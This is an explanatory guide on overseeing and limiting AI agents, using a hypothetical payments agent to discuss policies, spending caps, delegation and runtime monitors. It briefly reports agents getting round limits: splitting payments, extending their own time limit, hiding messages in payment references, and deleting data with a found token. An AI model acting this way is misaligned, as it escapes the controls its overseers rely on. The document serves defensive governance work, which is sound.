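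OpenAI has since added live monitoring of its models during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae reports that Kwon credits this with allowing the company to tell the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. This is one case, described by the company itself, but 48 hours is much better than the 83 days before the Medicare notification.

### What reviewers need to do the work well

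Most companies won't have thousands of processors reading their logs, so they will depend on people who read records week after week. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people who did this for three months as part of their ordinary job. They tutored a university statistics course in which 159 students worked on exercises with an AI learning assistant. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with students, far too many for the tutors to follow live. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

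The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. In the ninth week, they changed the review screen so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, discuss them with other tutors, receive comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, telling it to keep explanations short and give less away in hints. This was the only time during the study that the feedback changed the assistant.

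The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. Their main complaints were that the task was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether it did any good. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. They mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings. Practice alone didn't make them feel more competent. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor's ratings rose for *mastery*, which covers clear goals and feedback on one's work. After the changes, the ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors.

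Tutors particularly valued the filter and the page where they could discuss conversations with one another. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can solve this if the corrections don't visibly change the system. The tutors had little causal power, which is one of the conditions for effective oversight, and this lowered their motivation.

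The tutors also contradicted themselves and each other. One noticed that they had seen something as a problem in one chat and judged it the opposite way in another. The tutors asked for a common standard, which they needed for the same reason the group leader with the secretary agent did. An interface can display a standard or show people where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision.

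The study is better evidence of what the work is like than of how well it protects anyone, because the researchers didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. Eight people are too few for statistical tests, and they used the new screen for only about three weeks. Since all the changes came at once, the questionnaires can't show which ones helped. Baum and Langer, who also wrote the philosophical case for anticipatory oversight, co-wrote the study. Still, the complaint about invisible effects is plausible for any reviewer who passes corrections on to someone else and doesn't see what happens to them.

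A deployer can address that complaint with fairly little effort. When the payments company's auditor reports the wrong tax code, the company should tell the auditor what it changed and search the next week's entries for the same error. If the error used to occur ten times a day and the search finds none, both the auditor and the company know that the report led to a correction that worked.

The filter, which let tutors choose the conversations that interested them, is more of a compromise. The sampling calculation holds only for random samples, and reviewers who pick what they read can easily miss an error in a dull call. If the company's four reviewers chose half of their 960 daily checks and took the other half at random, an error in the calls nobody chose would have to occur 230 times before they had a 90 per cent chance of seeing it. If the error occurred ten times a day, that would take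 23 days instead of 12.

Some tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could comment on a whole group at once. This would reduce the repetition and might make a pattern such as the declined supervision requests easier to spot. But the reviewer would then depend on the software to group and summarise the conversations correctly, so they should regularly check some of the originals.

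## Writing down what the agent may do

The tutors who reviewed the learning assistant asked for a common standard, and the group leader discovered hers only after her agent had turned students away. An employee would have picked up much of such a standard from training and colleagues. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can count on an agent to do the same, so the principal has to write the standard down.

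### The four parts of a normative agenda

The normative agenda they propose has four kinds of content, which overlap in practice:

- *Purposes*: what the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first when two conflict.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: which actions, tools, data and counterparties are open to the agent, and under what conditions.
- *Considerations*: the values, commitments and norms that should guide the agent where the rules don't settle a case.
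- *Escalation triggers*: when the agent must ask a person.

The finance manager doesn't have to invent all these limits because, as Baum and colleagues point out, people inherit many from their roles. The group leader's duty of confidentiality comes with her job at the institution, and her duty to students comes with being their supervisor. A company that has employed payment clerks probably has signing limits, which make a good first draft but may be too loose for an agent. A limit of 2,000 euros per payment works for a clerk partly because a clerk who checks each payment makes at most 30 an hour. The faulty copy of the agent made payments at a rate of 600 an hour, so the agent also needs a limit on how many payments it makes.

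Roles can also conflict. The finance manager wants to keep the company's cash for as long as possible, but also owes suppliers prompt payment. If the agenda doesn't rank these aims, the agent will, and the manager may not notice until a supplier complains.

### Powers the agent doesn't need

Computer security has a much older principle for setting these limits. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls it *least privilege*: every program and every user should have only the powers they need to do their job. The payments agent needs to read the supplier list but not edit it. If it can't edit the list, a forged email can't trick it into replacing a supplier's account number.

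Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI applied similar thinking to agents in 2023, when few people used them for serious work. Their paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed blocking some actions, requiring approval for others, such as large irreversible transactions, and having agents pause periodically until a person reauthorised them. It also noted that an agent might get around a block by emailing someone and persuading them to take the forbidden action. The payments agent could ask a colleague in purchasing to update a supplier's account number, so the company also needs a rule that the colleague never makes such a change on the agent's word alone.

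Limiting what an agent can reach is often easier than limiting what it can do, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026). For example, the company could give the agent a separate bank account that holds only enough money for one day. The agent then can't spend more than that, even if its other limits fail.

A list of permissions and prohibitions leaves out what the agent must do after a permitted action. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, therefore add *obligations*, duties that arise because the agent did something, and *dispensations*, which waive those duties. (Deontic logic is the logic of what one may, must and must not do.) They also specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict, instead of leaving this to the order in which the software reads the rules.

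One example is a payments agent. The agent may not make a high-value payment on its own, but a higher-priority permission overrides this prohibition if the treasury has approved the payment. The approved payment then obliges the agent to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, unless a dispensation waives the report because the payee is exempt. The engine refuses any action that no rule permits. It tracks the deadline for each obligation, but the agent has to fulfil the obligation.

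### Sorting the actions

Before writing rules, the company has to decide how much freedom each action deserves. It can do so in six steps:

1. List every tool, and divide each one by what the agent can do with it. "Send a payment" is too broad, because paying an account the company has used for years is much safer than paying a new one.
2. Find out how long each action stays reversible, and compare this with the time it would take someone to notice a mistake.
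3. Estimate the harm from one mistake, then from the same mistake repeated at full speed until someone stops it.
4. Ask whether software or a person can check the action against records the agent can't edit, and how long that takes.
5. Put the action in one of four classes: free, capped, approval required or forbidden.
6. Add up the time that the approvals will take. If it exceeds the reviewers' time, go back and make some of the actions easier to reverse or check.

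The agent can take an action freely if people can still undo it after the next review, or if it does little harm however often the agent repeats it. A cap suits an action that may be irreversible but does little harm each time and that software can mostly check. Approval suits an action where a single mistake could do a lot of harm or software can't judge it, but a person with the right documents can. The company should forbid any action the task doesn't require. It should also forbid an action if it couldn't accept the consequences and a reviewer would probably miss a mistake.

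Applied to the payments agent, the procedure gives this result:

| Action | Can people undo it? | Harm from one mistake | Who can check it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo | None by itself | Software | Free |
| Add a note to an invoice's record | Yes | Slight | Software or auditor | Free |
| Email a supplier about its own invoice | No | Usually slight | Software, in part | Capped |
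| Pay up to 2,000 euros to a known account | Rarely | Up to 2,000 euros | Software | Capped |
| Pay a larger sum | Rarely | The whole sum | Clerk | Approval required |
| Pay a new account | Rarely | The whole sum | Clerk, by phoning the supplier | Approval required |
| Change a supplier's account number | Yes, but not the payments made meanwhile | Every later payment | Clerk, if anyone notices | Forbidden |
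| Delete an order | Perhaps, from a backup | Loss of the evidence for later checks | Nobody, once it is gone | Forbidden |

The free class resembles a proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) to give agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. Shavit and colleagues similarly recommend that actions people can review only afterwards be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Existing software may not have four classes. *Agentao* (2026), for instance, describes a system with three outcomes: allow, ask or deny. Such a system can apply a cap by changing a permission from "allow" to "ask" once the agent reaches a certain number or sum.

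Suppose nine in ten of the company's 240 daily payments are for 2,000 euros or less and go to known accounts. The other 24 need approval, which takes a clerk 48 minutes a day.

### The payments agent's policy

The company can now write the policy in full.

*Purposes*

1. The agent should pay every valid invoice by its due date.
2. It should settle differences with suppliers by email.
3. Paying the right amount to the right supplier comes before paying on time.

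*Authorisation boundaries*

4. The agent may do only what this policy permits.
5. It may read invoices, orders, delivery notes and the supplier list, and add notes to an invoice's record.
6. It may pay an invoice without approval if the invoice cites an existing order, a delivery note confirms the goods, the amounts agree and the company has paid the account before.
7. Payments without approval may not exceed 2,000 euros each, 20 payments in any rolling hour, 200,000 euros in any rolling 24 hours, or 3,000 euros to one payee in any rolling seven days.
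8. The agent may email a supplier about that supplier's own invoices, at the address on the supplier list, up to five times a day.
9. Any other payment requires a clerk's approval.
10. The agent may not change the supplier list, the orders, the delivery notes or this policy, delete records, pay an invoice twice, divide an invoice into several payments, or give one supplier's information to another.
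11. After each payment, the agent must record the bank's reference. If it holds an invoice past the due date, it must tell the supplier, unless a clerk has already done so.
12. All copies and sub-agents share the limits in clauses 7 and 8. Sub-agents may read documents and draft emails, but not pay.
13. A clerk may approve a payment above the limits in clause 7, but may not lift a prohibition in clause 10.

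*Considerations*

14. Small suppliers may depend on prompt payment, so their invoices come first when there is a queue.
15. If a supplier and the company disagree about a delivery, the agent should not assume that either is right.

*Escalation triggers*

16. The agent must hand an invoice to a clerk if it can't find the order, if two emails have not settled a difference, if the supplier sends new bank details or asks for secrecy or unusual haste, if the agent reaches a limit, or if the policy doesn't cover the case.

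Whether software can enforce each clause is a separate matter, and clauses 14 and 15 will clearly be harder to enforce than clause 7.

The caps matter most when the other checks fail. The runaway copy in the earlier example sent 5,000 euros at a time, and each of those payments would now need approval. In the worst case, a fault gets past the checks in clause 6 and the copy sends exactly 2,000 euros each time. At 10 payments a minute, it reaches the hourly limit after two minutes and 20 payments, for a loss of 40,000 euros instead of 1.05 million. For the rest of that hour, the loss doesn't depend on how quickly the clerk reacts.

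It does after that, because the copy can send another 20 payments each hour. If nobody looks between six in the evening and nine the next morning, the hourly limit would allow 300 payments, worth 600,000 euros. The daily limit caps the loss at 200,000 euros. If the ordinary payments of up to 2,000 euros average 600 euros, they add up to about 130,000 euros a day, which leaves some room under the daily limit.

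The word "rolling" is important. Before each payment, the software counts the payments made in the previous 60 minutes, so the count never resets at a fixed time. If the limit applied to each clock hour instead, the count would return to zero on the hour. A fault that began at 2:58 would send 20 payments by 3:00 and another 20 by 3:02, and the company would lose 80,000 euros in four minutes.

The hourly limit should rarely delay ordinary payments. If they arrive at random, at nine an hour, about one a week will hit the limit and go to a clerk. Telephone engineers use the same calculation for busy lines, in this case with 20 lines and calls that last an hour. But invoices often bunch at the end of the month, so the company should test the limit against last year's payments before adopting it.

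### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Suppose an invoice for 10,000 euros needs approval, and the agent pays it in five instalments of 2,000. Each is within the limit for a single payment, and five payments are well below the hourly limit. The agent may do this without malice, because it treats the limit as an obstacle, like the research system that extended its own time limit. A dishonest supplier can get the same result by sending five smaller invoices.

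Clause 10 forbids dividing an invoice, but the software might not recognise a divided one. The limit per payee works regardless of the reason for the payments. The first payment of 2,000 euros goes through, but the second would bring the week's total to 4,000, so it goes to a clerk. The limit also flags a supplier who sends three genuine invoices for 1,200 euros each in one week. It misses anyone who takes one payment every seven days, which would yield the full 10,000 euros in about four weeks. A longer period would catch more splitting but create more work for the clerk. The software should also count by bank account as well as by name, or a supplier entered twice will get two allowances.

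With the rules in their example, Joshi and colleagues' engine would not detect the split, because it checks each action separately. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives another example of harmless steps with a harmful result: an agent reads a database and then emails someone outside the company, which may leak data. Ordinary access control can't detect this, because it grants each permission regardless of what the agent has already done.

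Tracking a total would not catch this either, so the policy needs rules about combinations of actions. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of blocking unauthorised network traffic after an agent has opened sensitive local data. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, generalises this into a list of action types that an agent may not combine within one session. To test it, he assumed that an attacker had already taken over the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks, the success rate of attempts to send data out fell from 75–100 per cent to zero. His system also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in a second test set.

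These are very good results for the combinations on the list. However, Muruaga's proof that no forbidden result can get through assumes that the list is complete, and a list that fits published attacks may not fit a company's own agent. The restrictions also made the agents less useful, lowering their scores by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

Banned combinations of actions also have to be defined precisely. The payments agent has to read a supplier's prices and email that supplier about them, so a ban on "read prices, then send email" would stop it from doing its job. The rule has to block the email only if it is going to a different supplier from the one whose prices the agent read. Even then, an agent that has read one supplier's prices couldn't email any other supplier for the rest of the session. It is simpler to start a new session, with an empty memory,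 for each invoice.

*Sapien*, a policy system, works the other way round, with a list of the sequences that an agent may follow. As *Sapien* (2026) explains, the software adds the proposed call to the history so far and allows it only if the result could be the beginning of a permitted sequence. The rule can also carry a value from one step to the next. For order number *n*, the payments agent's sequence might be:

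*read invoice citing n → open order n → find delivery note for n → pay against n*

This would have stopped the agent when it opened order 4417 for an invoice that cited 4471. It would also stop the agent when a supplier had a good reason to replace one order with another, unless the author of the policy had thought of that.

Combinations can also involve several agents. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank that must keep its advisers' information from its traders. An advisory agent that knows about pending deals gives a task to a trading agent, then holds the answer alongside the restricted information. Neither agent has broken its own rules, so Kaptein and colleagues conclude that limits must cover the whole organisation. They built no system to test this, but the payments example supports it. If each of the 50 copies had its own hourly limit, a fault in the software they all run could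 cost 2 million euros in an hour instead of 40,000. Muruaga's method can miss combinations like this because it keeps a separate history for each session. If five copies each paid 2,000 euros in separate sessions, it would not add the payments together.

### Handing work to sub-agents

An agent can also pass part of its task to other agents, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the permissions passed along are often not narrowed to fit the smaller task. An agent that only has to summarise a document shouldn't inherit the right to edit it. The remedy is to let agents narrow the permissions they pass on, for instance by adding a time limit, a maximum number of uses or a single permitted recipient, but never widen them.

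*DelegateGuard* (2026) requires a sub-agent's purpose to fall within that of the agent above it. The sub-agent's types of data, operations and destinations must be subsets of that agent's, and it must have fewer further levels of delegation available. So an agent that summarises confidential contracts could give a formatting agent the right to transform the text and send it to the user, but not to send it to an outside web address. In *AgentCap* (2026), a request for wider authority is invalid, so no one can grant it.

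Muruaga writes the same idea as a formula. If an agent has the scope *S₁* and the sub-agent's role has the scope *S₂*, the sub-agent receives:

*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

*R* is the set of resources an agent may use, *A* its types of action, *D* the classes of data and *X* the forbidden combinations. The sub-agent may do only what both scopes permit, and it may not use any combination that either scope forbids.

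Narrowing each sub-agent's permissions doesn't limit what they do together. Suppose the payments agent could delegate payments, has used 15 of its 20 for the hour and creates five sub-agents:

| What each sub-agent receives | Further payments possible | Possible loss in euros |
|---|---|---|
| A new allowance of 20 | 100 | 200,000 |
| The 5 that remain | 25 | 50,000 |
| A share in one common count | 5 | 10,000 |

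None of the sub-agents in the table has a higher limit than the agent that created it. Muruaga's budgets rule out the first row, because a sub-agent inherits what the agents above it have already spent. But his theorem compares each agent with the one above it, so by itself it doesn't rule out the second row, where five agents spend the same remainder. Clause 12 therefore requires a common count.

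The company should also decide whether an agent may pass on a permission to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that an agent can be good at a task without being able to judge whether another agent is trustworthy. Clause 12 avoids this problem for payments by letting only the main agent make them.

### Why no policy is complete

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the reasons for this to AI. People drafting a contract can't think of every situation, and covering all the ones they do think of would cost too much. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or verify. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know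 more later or want a third party, such as a court, to settle the matter.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A person whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, because human contracts have implied terms. These terms come from law, custom and the prospect of losing one's job, and people know how to work them out.

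Today's agents are somewhere in between. A language model has learned a lot about human customs and would probably avoid the vase without being told to. But Baum and colleagues cite tests in which language models did well on prepared ethical cases and struggled when they had to find the morally relevant details in a mass of other material. Handling an inbox is closer to the second kind of test, so the company can't assume that the agent will fill gaps in its instructions as a good clerk would.

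Writing more targets into the policy may make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research that found that rewarding the measurable part of a job can harm the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect creative problem-solving. Their argument is about rewards in training, so it applies less directly to written instructions. Still, if the company judged its agent only by the number of invoices paid on time, whoever adjusted the instructions would be under pressure to let doubtful invoices through.

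The deliberate gaps are more useful. Revising the policy after inspection is like renegotiating a contract, and an escalation trigger is like bringing in a third party to complete it. Clause 16 triggers escalation in every case the policy doesn't cover, but the agent first has to recognise that the case isn't covered.

An author can also cover unforeseen cases by writing a standard instead of a rule. "Pay no more than 2,000 euros without approval" is a rule, which software can apply in milliseconds. "Pay only what a careful finance manager would pay" is a standard, which someone has to interpret each time. *Sapien* accepts conditions in ordinary language and has a language model judge whether they are met. The model can apply standards fast enough to keep up with the agent, but it can make errors like those of Claude Code's classifier, which sometimes inferred permission that the user hadn't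 given.

Baum and colleagues give a deeper reason why a list of rules can't be complete. Many practical reasons are *defeasible*, meaning they hold by default until some further fact defeats them. The group leader's agent may normally decline interview requests from journalists. But if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator, the permission lapses, and no rewording of the original rule could have anticipated every such fact. Baum and colleagues draw on two philosophers, using John Horty's account of reasons as defaults with exceptions and priorities, and Jonathan Dancy's stronger idea that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, a supplier's plea for urgent payment is a reason to hurry if the supplier is small and the order is in place, but a reason to stop if the same email contains a new account number.

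They conclude that an agenda should include the reasons for its rules. If the company explains that it pays on time because late payment hurts suppliers, the agent has grounds to wait when a supplier asks for a later date. Joshi and colleagues' priorities can represent an exception like this only if somebody has already thought of it.

An agent that may set aside any rule for a good enough reason has no firm limits, and a fraudster may try to supply such a reason by email. The payments policy therefore gives the agent different discretion over each type of clause. The agent may weigh the considerations against one another and against the facts, but only a clerk can make an exception to the spending limits, and changing a prohibition requires a new policy.

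### Allow-lists and block-lists

A policy also has to determine whether the agent may take actions the policy doesn't mention. With an allow-list, the agent may do only what is listed, while with a block-list it may do anything that isn't listed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles favour allow-lists. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the relevant principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

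The best argument for an allow-list is that people notice its omissions. If the author forgets something the agent needs, work stops and somebody complains, whereas a dangerous action missing from a block-list goes unnoticed until the agent takes it. Joshi and colleagues' example seems to leave out something the agent needs. As printed, their payments policy permits payments that the treasury has approved and refuses anything no rule permits, but it has no rule permitting ordinary small payments. Unless another policy permitted them, the engine would refuse them all, and the company would soon notice.

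An agent can also do harm by not acting. If it refuses to make a payment at night, there may be nobody to review the refusal until morning, and the supplier has to wait for the money. For payments, wrongly refusing is usually less harmful than wrongly paying, but refusing could be the worse mistake for an agent that shuts a valve when pressure rises.

An allow-list is also only as strict as the broadest action on it. If it includes "send an email", the agent can write almost anything to anyone, and if it includes "run code", the agent may be able to write its own program for sending email, as Kaptein and colleagues point out. The company should replace broad tools with narrow ones where it can, such as one that emails only the address on the supplier list. Where a tool has to stay broad, a short block-list helps. For emails, clause 8 of the policy allows correspondence and clause 10 forbids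 passing on another supplier's information. The prohibition has to take precedence, so the software in *Agentao* checks the most serious prohibitions before it applies any ordinary rule.

### When limits are too tight

Shavit and colleagues recognised that every restriction has to be worth the usefulness it takes away. Suppose the finance manager, after reading about a fraud, lowers the limit for payments without approval from 2,000 euros to 500, and half of all payments are above the new limit. The clerk now has 120 payments a day to approve instead of 24, which takes four hours instead of 48 minutes. The largest payment that can go wrong without a clerk seeing it is now 500 euros instead of 2,000. But the clerk may start approving by habit, which would make the large payments less safe than before.

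Tight limits can also lead an agent to find a way around them, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that it may be one nobody anticipated. An agent that has used up its five emails to a supplier might put its question in the reference field of a one-cent payment. The company should therefore review each refusal and what the agent did next.

People also look for ways around the limits. Many users of coding agents turned off permission prompts, and a finance department with a four-hour queue will be tempted to raise the limit to 10,000 euros on a busy afternoon. Joshi and colleagues call the gradual version *authority creep*. A company starts with a cautious pilot, relaxes confirmations one by one, and ends up with an agent that has far more power than anyone assessed. They quote an account from financial services in which "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all".

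Their remedy is to make the threshold part of the policy, so that raising it requires the same authorisation as any other change and leaves a record. A manager under pressure can still carelessly authorise a higher limit in a minute. The company can make that less likely by basing the first limits on its past payments, as with the hourly cap, and by counting how often each limit stops a correct payment. If the 2,000-euro limit stops 24 correct payments a day and the clerk has time for them, there is no reason to raise it. If one reliable supplier accounts for 15 of them, the manager can raise the limit for that supplier only.

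## Making the limits hold while the agent runs

Knight Capital had a limit on the right account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The payments company would make a similar mistake if it pasted its policy into the agent's instructions and assumed the agent would follow it. For each limit, the company has to decide where in the system to put it and check that it works there.

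### Three places to put a limit

Baum and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mechanisms that can bind an agent to its agenda. *Alignment* shapes the model's dispositions so that it tends to respect a limit. *Internal containment* uses part of the agent's software to restrict what the agent can do regardless of those dispositions, for example by checking each tool call. *External containment* uses the infrastructure around the agent, for example by restricting which networks it can reach.

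The policy's limit of 3,000 euros to one payee in seven days could go in any of these places. The company could state it in the agent's instructions and rely on the model's training to make it obey. The software that passes on the model's tool calls could add up the payments and check the total first. Or a separate server could hold the bank password and refuse any payment that would exceed the limit.

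A well-trained model can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for, such as an email that is accurate but misleading. But it isn't certain to keep to a limit. If it broke the payee limit once in 1,000 payments, the company would have a breach about every four days. The model's dispositions are also slow to change if that means retraining it, whereas the finance manager can change a limit on a server in a minute.

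A check inside the agent's software can use the data the agent is working with, such as an open invoice, but a fault or attacker that compromises the agent may also compromise the check. A check on a separate server is harder to tamper with but has less information. For a payment, it receives only an amount and an account number, so it can't verify that the company owes the money unless it can look up the invoice itself.

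Baum and colleagues see the three families as complementary. For the payments policy, it makes sense to enforce the spending limits and prohibitions outside the agent and to enforce the order of steps for each invoice inside it. The model has to handle the clause about disputed deliveries, because software can't check whether the agent has assumed that one side is right.

### A point that every action has to pass

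The separate server is an enforcement point. For it to work, the company has to meet three conditions, which computer scientists set out long before anyone built agents on language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes them for any program that monitors another:

- *Complete mediation*: every relevant action passes through the enforcement point.
- *Isolation*: the agent can't alter the enforcement point or its records.
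- *Control*: the enforcement point can actually stop the action.

Knight had a limit, but no control enforced it. At PocketOS, the agent found a token that let it delete data without mediation, bypassing the website's safeguards.

Complete mediation is the hardest condition to meet because an agent may have several ways to do the same thing. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that a rule against sending works only if its author has found them all. The payments agent might be able to pay through the bank's interface, a button in the accounting software or a card saved at an online shop. Taking away the agent's access is safer than watching each of these routes. If only the server has the bank password, and the agent's machine can reach only the server and the few tools the agent needs, a forgotten route is much less likely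 to work.

Isolation applies to the records as well as the program. If the agent can edit the list of past payments, it can reset a payee's total to zero.

With 50 copies of the agent running, the server has to check the limit and reserve the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Suppose two copies each ask to pay the same supplier 2,000 euros at the same moment. If the server looks up the total for both requests before recording either payment, it finds zero both times and allows both, and the supplier receives 4,000 euros. With all 50 copies, the company would pay 100,000 euros. The server also has to release the reserved amount if the payment fails.

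The company also has to decide what happens when the server breaks down. If only the server has the password, payments stop, but if the agent has another way to pay, nothing enforces the limit during the outage.

### Can better training replace the enforcement point?

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that companies will still need these measures, however much training and filters improve. McCann works for Mashin, a software company that may have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

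It starts from two boundaries, one around everything a system can do and the other around everything its rules cover. Different people usually draw them at different times, so they rarely match. Anything the system can do that no rule covers is a risk. For example, an agent whose emails pass through a filter may still be able to send confidential data out through its web browser. McCann calls a rule that covers something the system can't do "governance theater", because it prevents nothing and makes the coverage look better than it is.

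To close the gap by judging behaviour, a checker would have to decide whether a program's actions comply with the policy. McCann applies Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. By this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way. Complying with the policy is one such behaviour. McCann concludes that every filter and every form of training leaves some errors, and that a better design avoids the question. In this design, the model only describes an action in a structured request, and a single boundary carries out the request or refuses it. A computer can always decide whether a request has the required permission.

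Rice's theorem doesn't support all that McCann concludes from it. It rules out a checker that correctly predicts the behaviour of every program, but an enforcement point only has to decide whether to allow the next proposed action, given the actions so far. It can easily add a payment of 2,000 to a total and compare the result with a limit of 3,000, whatever program proposed the payment, and McCann's own design relies on this. A checker can also avoid approving any bad program if it rejects some good ones. The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. The miss rate of Claude Code's classifier is a measurement, and the theorem is consistent with a far lower one.

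McCann also calculates what happens when a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways an agent can act:

*chance of at least one uncovered action in n actions = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*

This gives 63 per cent after 100 actions and more than 99.9 per cent after 1,000. The formula assumes that each action has an independent 1 per cent chance of taking an uncovered route, but a real agent uses the same few tools repeatedly. Uncovered actions are usually harmless. At the payments company, 480 of a day's 48,000 calls would go unchecked. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful call would get through about every two days. The true rate could be much higher if the agent tried another route whenever a check blocked the first.

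Training can make a forbidden payment unlikely, but taking away the password makes it impossible if the agent has no other way to pay. This difference justifies the extra work for actions that people can't undo.

But the enforcement point can't replace training either. A forged invoice can lead to a well-formed request. If a rule depends on meaning, such as a rule against misleading suppliers, a model or a person has to judge each case and will sometimes be wrong. McCann accepts that his guarantee doesn't cover whether the policy is good, and that training and filters remain essential for what a model writes.

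He also holds that nobody can add full coverage to a finished system, because most agent frameworks let the same code both compute and act. He is right if full coverage means a proof that no action escapes the limits, but a company with an existing agent can still get much of the benefit by removing the agent's passwords and restricting its network access.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect enforcement point can't enforce every rule. Schneider considers a monitor that watches a program one step at a time and halts it before a forbidden step. The monitor has a record of what the program has done but no information about what it will do next. He proves that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, a technical term for rules that forbid some definite bad event.

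More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point where nothing can put it right. If σ is a run that breaks the rule, then:

*there is a step i such that σ[..i] followed by τ breaks the rule, for every τ*

Here σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of the run, and τ is any way it might continue.

The payee limit is a safety property, because once a payment takes the total above 3,000 euros, no later action changes the fact that the agent exceeded the limit. Schneider represents such rules as *security automata*, which consist of states and permitted moves between them. If we ignore the seven-day period for now, the automaton for the payee limit has a state for each permitted total paid to the supplier, from 0 to 3,000 euros, and starts at 0. A payment moves it to the new total if that total is no more than 3,000 euros. Otherwise there is no permitted move, and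 the monitor stops the agent. Actions that don't pay this supplier leave the state unchanged.

Suppose the agent pays a supplier 2,000 euros on Monday and 900 on Wednesday, which puts the automaton in the state for 2,900. On Thursday it proposes to pay 200. The automaton has no state for 3,100, so the monitor blocks the payment. To handle the seven-day period, the automaton also has to store the date of each payment. By the following Tuesday, Monday's 2,000 euros no longer count, so the total is back at 900 and the monitor allows the payment of 200.

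After refusing a payment, the company can tell the agent that the payment is blocked and send the invoice to a clerk, rather than halt the whole agent. Schneider points out that a monitor that can either notify the program or halt it can't enforce any more rules than one that can only halt it.

Such a monitor can't enforce the rule "Every valid invoice eventually gets paid." However long an invoice has waited, the agent might still pay it tomorrow, so no finite record proves a breach. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a *liveness property*, because it requires something good to happen. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller can respond by doing nothing.

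A deadline makes the agent's duty to pay a safety property, because a breach then happens on a definite day. The monitor still can't enforce the rule, because halting the agent doesn't stop the due date from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource.

Other rules depend on what the agent would have done in different circumstances. An email to one supplier gives away another's prices if it would have read differently had those prices been different. A single run can't show this. Schneider notes that monitors deal with information leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file. A requirement to give a small supplier the same answer a large one would have received raises the same problem, which helps to explain why the company's refusals are much harder to police than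 its payments.

Applied to the payments policy, the theory gives these results:

| Rule | Can a halting monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than 3,000 euros to a payee in seven days | Yes | The payment that exceeds the limit is itself the breach |
| Pay every valid invoice by its due date | No | Halting the agent doesn't stop the clock |
| Record the bank's reference after each payment | In part | It can block the next payment until the record exists but can't create the record |
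| Keep one supplier's information from another | Only through a stricter rule | One run doesn't show what the agent would otherwise have written |

### When the monitor may change actions

A monitor that can do more than halt the program can enforce some of the missing rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor. A *truncation automaton* can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors. A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program continue, and an *insertion automaton* can add actions. An *edit automaton* can both drop and add actions. At the payments company, a monitor with these powers could drop a second payment for the same invoice, write the bank's reference into the record, or hold a payment back and send it once a clerk has approved it.

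Ligatti and colleagues set two conditions for enforcing a rule properly. Everything the monitor lets out must obey the rule, and a run that already obeyed the rule must keep its meaning. Without the second condition, a monitor that blocked every action would count as a success.

Surprisingly, they show that the extra powers don't let the monitor enforce anything beyond safety properties if a program may attempt any actions in any order and the monitor must pass on each permitted action before it considers the next. Suppose an agent must record every payment it makes. If the monitor lets a payment through and the agent stops before recording it, the record is missing. But if the monitor changes anything, it may be interfering with an agent that was about to record the payment anyway.

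The extra powers help when some changes make no difference. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding and may harmlessly show it twice. The monitor can therefore add the step of showing a ticket whenever someone boards without having done so. Similarly, the company's server can record the bank's reference with every payment, because it does no harm if the agent records it again. This doesn't work for the payments themselves, because repeating a payment sends the money twice.

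It also helps if something already restricts what the agent's software can do. If the developers have built it to always record a payment before closing, the monitor can let the payment through because the record will follow.

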